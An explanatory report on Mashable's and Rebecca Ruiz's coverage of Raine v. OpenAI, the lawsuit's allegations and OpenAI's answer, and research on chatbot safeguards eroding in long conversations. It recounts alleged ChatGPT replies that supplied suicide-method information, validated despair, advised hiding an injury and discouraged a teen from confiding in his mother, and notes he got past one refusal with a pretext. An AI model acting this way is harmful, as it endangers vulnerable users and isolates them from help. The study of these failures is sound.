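# Rebecca Ruiz's reporting on ChatGPT, teen suicide and Raine v. OpenAI

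## Who is Rebecca Ruiz, and how did Mashable cover the Raine lawsuit?

Rebecca Ruiz is a senior reporter at Mashable, an American technology and digital culture news site, and writes mostly about mental health. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over their son's suicide. Mashable reported on the suit, Raine v. OpenAI, from its first day. The case closely matches Ruiz's beat. Her speaker profile for CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, is titled *Rebecca Ruiz* and mentions a particular interest in AI chatbots and the well-being of young people.

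Ruiz had written about mental health for over ten years, including at Forbes and NBC News Digital, when the Aspen Ideas festival published its profile of her, Aspen Ideas' *Rebecca Ruiz*. Another profile, *Rebecca Ruiz*, also lists her as a former director of special reports at The American Prospect and includes suicide and trauma among the subjects on which she can advise other journalists. She has written most of Mashable's mental health coverage. On a copy of the site's mental health page from about the middle of 2025, *More Mental Health*, 24 of the 25 headlines carry her byline.

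Several of those headlines concern 7 Cups, an online service where people in distress can talk to strangers who have signed up to listen. Ruiz wrote five stories about it. In *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers of online teen peer-support*, an interview for the Association of Health Care Journalists, she said she had planned only a simple guide to such services. Then she found users' complaints on Reddit and Medium, and a university report noting that California had ended a multimillion-dollar contract with 7 Cups without explanation. She opened so many fake accounts on the platform, some as a minor and some as an adult, that she lost count. Other services were harder to enter because most charged. Ruiz also said platforms have a commercial reason to keep identity checks weak, because they need large numbers of users to attract employers and insurers, and every check turns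 some users away.

Ruiz was reporting on AI before the Raine suit. The same page lists "AI companions unsafe for teens under 18, researchers say", about tests of chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It also lists a piece on therapists who record sessions with AI and one on a week's trial of an AI journal.

She also wrote about "AI psychosis", a loose name for the paranoia and delusions that some people develop during heavy chatbot use. Karen Blum's *AI psychosis*, which draws on an interview with Ruiz, describes how she reported that story. The idea came from a New York Times report on delusions in very long ChatGPT conversations. A week later Ruiz saw a post by a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who had admitted 12 people to hospital that year with what he called AI-related psychosis. She interviewed him, then an American Psychiatric Association specialist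 in mental health technology, then the founder of a support project for people who have been through such episodes. She wanted partly to make the subject less alarming. The experts did not think that AI causes psychosis by itself, though the psychiatrist thought it could "supercharge" an existing vulnerability. She told Blum that health reporters should treat chatbots as a public health story.

### The case and its terms

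Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed a wrongful death suit in San Francisco Superior Court for themselves and their son's estate (plaintiffs' press release, Tech Justice Law Project, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning*, 2025). They are suing OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and company employees and investors. Their claims are defective design, failure to warn, negligence, and deceptive practices under California's Unfair Competition Law (Hendrix, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI knowingly put profit above safety when it launched the model he used (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies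 responsibility. Other families have since sued the company over deaths and self-harm, and KQED reported on their cases on 1 December 2026 in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT gives it the conversation so far, and the model produces the next reply a piece at a time. Without safeguards, it would continue a dangerous conversation as readily as a harmless one. OpenAI's safeguards include further training, filters that check messages, and product rules. They are meant to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful help and to steer people in crisis towards support. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to answer with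 empathy, and to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which means the 988 crisis line in the United States and the Samaritans in Britain.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate whatever the user says. Training is one source of it, because developers adjust a model partly according to which answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. The tendency is near the centre of the Raines' case. In their complaint, they allege that ChatGPT was designed "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". Ruiz told Blum about a similar pattern in chatbots generally. The chatbot affirms the user and sounds authoritative. The user, who has begun to treat it as a person, takes the agreement as confirmation and goes further, and the chatbot affirms that too.

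### Mashable's two main articles

It is unclear how much of Mashable's coverage of the case Ruiz wrote. The two main articles, from August and December 2025, circulate in republished copies without bylines. The mental health page lists many of her articles but is too old to include these, since its newest item reviews a television season from June 2025, two months before the Raines sued. Ruiz may have written either article, or others on the case, but for now both can only be credited to Mashable.

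The first Mashable article appeared on the day of the filing, and Creative Collaboration's *Dead teen's family files wrongful death suit against OpenAI, a first* (2025) is a copy of it. Hendrix notes that the New York Times and NBC News had broken the story, and Mashable credited the Times in its opening sentence. Much of the article's information about Adam comes from the Times, including his parents' account of how often he raised suicide with ChatGPT and a photograph of his printed conversations covering a table in the family's home. The allegations come from the complaint, and Mashable mostly attributes them with "the suit claimed". The article contains no interview of its own with the parents or their lawyers.

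Mashable mainly added context. It mentioned other deaths that news reports had linked to chatbots, including that of a 76-year-old man with signs of dementia who died while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot persona. It noted that Altman had expressed concern that summer about young people who would not make a decision without ChatGPT. It also cited a warning to technology companies from 44 state attorneys general and a Common Sense Media report that up to 52 percent of teenagers regularly used AI companions. It gave OpenAI's side on the day of the filing, including the company's condolences, its description of the safeguards and its admission that they can weaken in long conversations.

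The original reporting that stands out is an email from Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, who has studied chatbots and mental health. Laestadius pointed out that suicide rates among young Americans were rising before chatbots existed and had only recently begun to fall. In a group already at higher risk, Laestadius wrote, a chatbot might encourage a harmful act that the person would otherwise have avoided, feed "rumination or delusional thinking", or discourage a teenager from seeking help elsewhere. Laestadius also advised parents to talk to their teenagers about the limits of chatbots and the harm of excessive use.

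The comment is useful in a story about one family because it explains how a product could raise risk without being the only cause of a death. But it describes only what could happen, and includes no estimate of how often it does and no judgement on Adam's conversations. The trend also limits how much anyone can blame on chatbots, because the earlier rise in suicides had other causes.

The article's other outside source is Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, which was assisting the plaintiffs with the suit. She called the death the "inevitable outcome" of an industry that seeks market dominance. Mashable took the quote from a press release and disclosed the center's involvement.

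Other parts of the article are less careful. It states, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the tragedy "reveals the severe limitations" of AI therapy, which treats part of the dispute as settled on the day the suit was filed. It also says, without citing a source, that a human therapist would have to report a patient who was a danger to themselves, though the legal duty varies by state. Finally, it repeats OpenAI's claim that its newer model, GPT-5, had cut "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. The article does not give GPT-4o's rate or explain what counted as non-ideal, so readers cannot tell how many bad answers remained.

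The "first" in the headline also needs qualifying. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, but a family had brought a similar one against the companion service Character.AI the previous autumn. Mashable mentioned that case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reported how the judge had ruled in it, which mattered more for the Raines' prospects. The judge had let most of the claims proceed and had rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

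In September 2025 Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee with two other parents, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records, and in November OpenAI set out its defence in court. Mashable's second article, *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, followed on 18 December, according to a copy with a different headline, Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI* (2025). The article reported that OpenAI had announced new principles for users under 18 in the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, and mentioned the Raine case as background. It said that OpenAI had denied the allegations but gave none of its reasons, so a reader who knew the case only from Mashable's two articles would have known the parents' account in some detail and almost nothing of the company's legal answer.

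Mashable reported that the update "should" make ChatGPT take extra care with certain topics, "according to the company". That wording was fair for a promise, but Mashable did not test the promise. The only expert it named, Arthur C. Evans Jr., came from OpenAI's own blog post. He is chief executive of the American Psychological Association, which had commented on a draft of the principles. Mashable gave one sentence to the child safety and mental health experts, whom it did not name, who had recently judged chatbots unsafe for teenagers' conversations about their mental health. Ruiz had made fake accounts to see how 7 Cups treated a minor. Readers would have learned more about the new principles from a few similar trials on a teenager's ChatGPT account than from Evans's general remark that AI tools might benefit young people if balanced with human contact.

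### Crisis lines and the Ziff Davis disclosure

Both articles end with nearly the same list of crisis resources. It starts with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call or text, followed by the Trans Lifeline, the Trevor Project, Crisis Text Line, the NAMI HelpLine and a list of services in other countries. The August article also leaves out how Adam died, which some other reports included that day. Both choices follow the usual advice for reporting on suicide. Ruiz advises on such reporting as a member of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's advisory committee on ethical reporting, but this doesn't show that she worked on these articles.

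Below the crisis lines, each article discloses that Mashable's parent company, Ziff Davis, sued OpenAI in April 2025, alleging that OpenAI infringed its copyrights in training and running its AI systems. The disclosure is accurate, but Ziff Davis' *Complaint* (2025) also alleges violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, unjust enrichment and trademark dilution (harm to the distinctiveness or reputation of a famous name). The complaint lists Mashable among the company's publications.

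A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed some of the claims in that case in December 2025. Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* dates its report of the ruling to December 16, two days before Mashable's article on the teen principles. Courthouse News reported that the judge found Mashable to be the only Ziff Davis brand famous enough for a dilution claim over ChatGPT's output. Mashable's article repeated the standard sentence about copyright but did not mention that the dispute also involved Mashable's own name.

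A publisher in that position has a financial interest in a court finding against OpenAI, and readers should know that. The two articles show little sign of this interest. The first covers OpenAI's statement and safety claims at some length. The main fault of the second is that it relies heavily on the company's announcement, with too little independent checking.

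## What does the lawsuit say ChatGPT did, and how does OpenAI answer?

The Raines have filed two versions of their complaint. Courthouse News holds a copy of the first, the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* of 26 August 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC filed the second, the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, on 22 October 2025. It quotes at length from Adam's ChatGPT conversations, which his parents found when they searched his devices after his death. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. In a statement published the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats, but it did not call the quotations false.

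### From homework to the last night

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He also asked about universities and California's rules for new drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely and felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, but did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out.

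The Raines see these replies as validation of their son's despair. Some look like ordinary sympathetic listening when read alone. On 10 March 2025, for example, ChatGPT told Adam that what he described was active suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The parents' case depends more on what they say happened alongside such replies.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025. He would ask, it would supply details, sometimes with a crisis line, and he would ask for more. Once, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but Adam got past this by offering the kind of explanation it had suggested shortly before. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours a day by March.

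According to the amended complaint, Adam attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April and told ChatGPT about each attempt. After the second, ChatGPT advised him on how to hide an injury. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see it and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me." After the third attempt, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, when he described a difficult talk with his mother, it said that it was wise for now to "avoid opening up to your mom about this kind of pain". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. These exchanges are among the most damaging for OpenAI because its safeguards are supposed to steer a person in crisis towards other people.

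In April, according to the parents, ChatGPT discussed Adam's plans in admiring terms and offered to help him write a note to his family. The amended complaint's introduction dates that offer to five days before his death, but its detailed chronology dates it to the early hours of 10 April, one day before. On the last night, ChatGPT allegedly helped him take alcohol without waking his parents, then answered technical questions about a photograph of his preparations. He died on 11 April 2025, and his mother found him a few hours after his last messages.

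Matthew Raine gave the same account in his Senate testimony on 16 September 2025, describing ChatGPT as a homework helper that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". Other parents also testified, including Megan Garcia, who had brought the earlier suit against Character.AI. Raine learned of the conversations by reading them afterwards, so his testimony is not independent evidence of what ChatGPT wrote.

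### What the family has to prove

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes suits like this one as attempts to apply familiar injury law to a new situation. The Raines bring seven overlapping claims:

- Design defect, under strict liability. The family does not have to show that OpenAI was careless. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Adam must have used ChatGPT in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the defect must have been a substantial factor in his death.
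- Failure to warn, also under strict liability. OpenAI must have known of the danger, or have been able to know of it from the science of the time, and have given no adequate warning. The missing warning must also have been a substantial factor in the death.
- Negligence, in two claims that cover the same design and the same missing warnings. Here the family must show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this contributed to his death.
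- Unfair competition. The parents must show an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice. They cite California's law against deliberately encouraging a suicide and its licensing rules for psychologists.
- Wrongful death, and a survival action. The first compensates the parents for their own loss if OpenAI's wrongful act or neglect caused the death. The second lets them pursue the claims that Adam could have brought had he lived, including for his suffering before he died.

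The Raines also want punitive damages, alleging "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. They ask the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including age verification, alerts to parents, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Strict liability applies to products, and the parents' lawyers describe ChatGPT as a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service, the negligence claims would matter more. Another possible obstacle is Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply, because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

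### Flagged messages and changed rules

OpenAI has a moderation system that scores messages and images for how likely they are to involve self-harm. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet no system ended a conversation or alerted his parents, and nobody at OpenAI stepped in.

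The scores bear directly on what OpenAI knew or should have known, but the amended complaint does not explain how the lawyers obtained them. If the system recorded them while Adam was typing, OpenAI had notice of a crisis. If the lawyers ran his messages through the company's moderation tool afterwards, the scores show that OpenAI could have detected the crisis, which is a weaker point. By the parents' own figures, the tool also missed the risk in the last photograph, giving it a self-harm score of 0 percent.

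The parents argue that a safer design was possible because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted books and, they say, stops the conversation when it does. But in their examples, ChatGPT only declines the request, and in one case it invites the user to ask for something else. The examples therefore support the argument for firm refusals better than the argument for ending conversations.

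In the October amendment, the Raines accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards. ChatGPT's July 2022 guidelines required it to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. When users raised mental health problems, ChatGPT was now to give them space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where applicable, and "not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the document on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. The new version covered self-harm in a section on taking care in risky situations, and did not list it under disallowed content.

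The quoted rules support part of the accusation, since OpenAI did want the model to stay in these conversations. But the 2022 rule was narrower than the ban on "any discussion of suicide" that the parents describe, and the February 2025 version still said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Elsewhere in the amended complaint, the parents write that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. On that reading, the replies about methods broke OpenAI's rules. A product that breaks its maker's safety rules may well be defective, but that doesn't show that OpenAI removed the rule on purpose, a separate accusation that would matter most for punitive damages.

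The parents also allege that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They base this on press reports and public statements by people who worked at the company.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI first argues that Adam was already at risk. He had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Dead Teen Violated TOS*, which quotes the technology site Ars Technica, puts their start at age 11. The Raines can hardly dispute that he said this, because they quote the same statement in their amended complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety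 features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI also cites earlier depression and a medication he was taking.

His history makes it harder to say how much ChatGPT contributed, but it does not defeat the claims, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. The parents also argue that a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some to be vulnerable and design with them in mind.

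OpenAI also argues that Adam had other sources. It says he told ChatGPT that he had obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI service and at least one website. If so, a refusal from ChatGPT might not have kept the information from him. But this answers only the part of the case about information, not the part about ChatGPT advising him against confiding in his mother after a painful talk with her.

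OpenAI says in its answer to the complaint that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). (MLex also puts his death in 2024, a year too early.) TechCrunch says the referrals took place over "roughly nine months" of use, but the dates in the complaint give a little over seven. The parents do not deny the referrals. They call some of them "perfunctory" and say that ChatGPT responded to several explicit statements of intent by gently suggesting that Adam seek help, then carried on. They also say that it often gave no warning at all. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a referral matters when ChatGPT goes on to give harmful help in the same conversation.

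According to MLex, OpenAI's answer also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to others, including people he trusted, in the weeks before he died, and that they had ignored him. The exchange about his mother and the injury fits that account, but his parents also use it as one of their main examples of ChatGPT deepening his isolation.

Finally, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. A press report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the company's terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the terms also restrict use by people under 18 and say that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". In a statement to reporters, carried by PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said the company "tries to find fault in everyone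 else". He objected in particular to the idea that Adam broke the terms by talking to ChatGPT in the way it was designed to encourage.

This looks like the weakest of OpenAI's arguments. The family has to show that Adam's use was foreseeable, and a company that forbids using its product for self-harm has plainly foreseen that some people will try. The age restriction has a similar problem. The parents allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats, had recorded that Adam was 16. They also allege that he had paid for a subscription since at least January 2025.

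### What the chat logs can settle

The full logs would show when each referral came, what ChatGPT wrote next, and how often it encouraged Adam to confide in someone, which the parents' excerpts may understate. The amended complaint's first account of the last exchange ends with ChatGPT describing his wish to die as a sign of tiredness, not weakness. A later passage quotes more of the same reply, in which ChatGPT asked him to talk "before you lean into anything final". That gives some support to OpenAI's objection that the quotations are selective. But the fuller version still contains no crisis line, and it comes after the technical answers.

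The totals that each side cites are less useful. "More than 100" referrals could be many or few, depending on how many messages called for one. The parents say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The 988 line's full name contains the word "suicide", so some of those mentions may be the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence.

The chat logs can't show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had refused to help or had urged him to tell his mother. His messages also give only his own view, written in great distress, of how other people responded to him. The quoted messages don't explain why he died in April after telling ChatGPT of a planned date in August. A jury would need evidence from family, friends, doctors and experts, and would still have to infer the answers. The parents' strongest evidence may be the exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted someone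 to stop him and ChatGPT advised against a step that might have led someone to do so. The exchange doesn't prove that he would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently, but it connects a specific reply to a lost chance of help.

OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, so in November 2025 outsiders could not check its account of them. On 17 December, OpenAI updated its statement to say that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest.

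### The case in December 2026

The families' litigation was still under way in San Francisco when KQED reported on it in December. It is unclear whether the Raines have a trial date. The known court orders in the coordinated cases concern how to organise the suits and do not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 California suits, including Raine v. OpenAI, so that one judge could manage them. Seven other sets of plaintiffs had asked for this. They argued that the cases involved the same product and the same likely defences, and that separate courts might rule inconsistently in an area with few appeal decisions. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13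 suits, probably because the plaintiffs had also submitted one that Murphy declined to include for the time being. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that, of the eight cases in the original request, five involved deaths and two minors.

Coordination slowed the Raines' case, at least at first. Murphy paused every case and barred motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. On 4 August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that he had approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay". MLex names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI in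 the coordinated litigation.

Many more suits have followed. Fortune (2025) reported seven in November 2025, over suicides and delusions, and OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers planned more. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) makes the same seven claims as the Raines' suit. Some cases concern violence against other people. A federal judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide to proceed alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas,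 Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints and many accusations that resemble the states' recently settled claims against Meta. They also counted five new private suits that week.

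## Why can ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations?

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in "common, short exchanges" and can become "less reliable in long interactions". Mashable quoted the statement in its article, according to Creative Collaboration's copy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, gives a fuller account. In its example, ChatGPT rightly suggests a hotline when a person mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation it may give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

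OpenAI acknowledges two other weaknesses in the post. Its filters, which it calls classifiers, had let through some material they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI was also still researching how to make safeguards carry over between conversations, so that a person who expressed suicidal intent in one chat would get a careful answer in another. People at OpenAI reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others, but the post describes no such review for self-harm.

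OpenAI conceded less than some headlines suggested. The company wrote that parts of the safety training "may degrade", but Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, stated this as fact. OpenAI's post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Adam Raine or accept that this weakness affected his conversations. It does not specify how often safeguards fail, how long a "long" interaction is, or which models are affected. Degradation in long conversations also wouldn't explain a harmful answer near the start of a new chat.

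"Degrade" is a loose word here. As a conversation goes on, the text the model has to continue changes, but the model and its training stay the same.

### How a long conversation changes the replies

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to help her save for a flat and to hold her to $200 a month for restaurants. When she asks about a $150 dinner the next day, ChatGPT reminds her of the limit. Later it agrees to an exception for a friend's birthday, and to another after she has a bad week at work. Sixty messages later she mentions a $90 tasting menu, and ChatGPT suggests a wine to go with it. She has spent $600 that month, though none of the replies looks absurd on its own.

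ChatGPT generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. At the start, the spending limit is most of what the model has to work with. By the sixtieth message, it is one line among dozens of friendly exchanges about food. In the recent exchanges, the user makes a request and the model approves it, so the most likely next reply is another approval. OpenAI accounts for this problem in its own tests. In its system card for GPT-5.1, a document on the model's safety, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models.

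Sycophancy has the same effect, because each approval encourages the woman to ask again. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness outside mental health. Models that had at first declined to commit to an answer adopted a later suggestion in up to half of cases, about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Larger models did better on some of these measures, but they were more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion after abstaining.

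Reassurance can also become excessive as a conversation goes on. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, none from OpenAI, in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated patients. In the version where the patients' distress grew along a fixed path, the models first overstepped a boundary after 9.21 turns on average. The most common breach was a promise that everything would certainly be fine. The researchers had written the patients to lead towards such a breach, so the result is better evidence of how this can happen than of how common it is.

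Training may matter too. If developers train a model to handle risk mainly on short examples, it gets less training on responding late in a long conversation than at the start. This would fit OpenAI's remark about short exchanges, but the company's post doesn't give the length of its training conversations.

Every model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a chat outgrows the window, the product must drop or condense the older part, and the $200 limit could disappear. ChatGPT's memory feature may not help in a new chat, because it could save the woman's love of tasting menus but not her budget.

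Finally, a filter that checks only the message about the $90 menu will miss the problem, which is the monthly total. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that with real risks, too, one message may seem harmless while the pattern across a long conversation is worrying. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* (2026) argues for judging where a whole conversation is heading. It argues that checks on single replies can also be too strict, for example by cutting off someone who describes self-harm while working towards an alternative.

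OpenAI accepts that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, that its filters sometimes underestimate danger, and that warning signs can be spread over several messages or chats. It has not explained in detail why the model's answers change. The roles of earlier replies, short training examples and accumulated agreement are inferences, though reasonable ones given how language models work. The context window is the most speculative explanation for ChatGPT, since OpenAI does not mention it in its posts on the subject.

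### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI published its first detailed figures two months after the suit, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the numbers a lot.

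The same post reported progress after an update to GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed OpenAI's policy 91 percent of the time, according to the company's automated graders, up from 77 percent for the August version. Clinicians compared 630 responses and found that the updated model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of ratings across the mental health topics, so their ratings are also somewhat uncertain.

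OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in long conversations, using a new set of hard cases based on real situations. This figure is the most relevant to the weakness it had admitted in August, and the improvement may well be large. But OpenAI did not state how long the conversations were or exactly what counted as reliable. Its chart covers conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Refusing such a request late in a long chat is essential, but it is a different task from noticing that someone who asks for nothing dangerous is getting worse.

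In the system card for GPT-5.1, released the following month, OpenAI reported that the "Instant" version did slightly worse on mental health than the October model, though better than the August one. By 2026 the company was also testing with simulated users. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm (OpenAI).

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* addressed risk that builds up gradually. The company had trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request. It had also added "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about serious earlier concerns. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them in later chats only when they bear on a serious risk.

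OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not give a starting point for either figure, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent, or from 20 to 30. OpenAI called the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

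### Independent tests with distressed users

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most direct test of gradual disclosure. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user spends 21 turns asking for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and gives five hints of trouble, such as poor sleep or a lost appetite. The researchers either put all five hints in the last message or spread them out, one every five turns. They then checked whether the model's final reply was at least as strong as the support workers thought it should be.

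| Model | Met the standard, hints in one message | Met the standard, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored a poor 3 percent, but when the hints were spread out, it still suggested some kind of support 71 percent of the time. It usually did so too gently, and it put the user's safety ahead of the task in only one of 270 conversations. The scoring was also strict in that only the final reply counted, so a model got no credit for offering help at an earlier hint.

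Both versions of each conversation were equally long, so the drop comes from spreading out the hints. This weakness differs from the one in OpenAI's hotline example, where the person states the danger openly and the model's safeguards later fail. A long chat can involve both. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' rules may explain some of the gap between companies, since OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to override what a user has asked for. Their data cannot confirm this.

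They also tested the models through a programming interface, without ChatGPT's filters, memory or safety summaries and with reasoning turned off. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the ordinary consumer versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in July and August 2026. The researchers wrote eight five-message conversations in which the risk of suicide became steadily clearer. The chatbots recommended suitable help in time in 12 of 24 live conversations. When the researchers put the same messages in one prompt and asked the chatbots to consider them all, they did so in 21 of 24.

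ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show this drop and did slightly better in live conversation, by the equivalent of one conversation in eight. The sample is tiny and five messages is a short conversation, but the test is closer than the Oxford one to what a ChatGPT user would see, and its scenarios end in an open crisis. More caution also led to false alarms. In control conversations with no sign of suicide risk, the three chatbots wrongly raised it in 18 percent of live replies and 22 percent of replies to the combined prompts.

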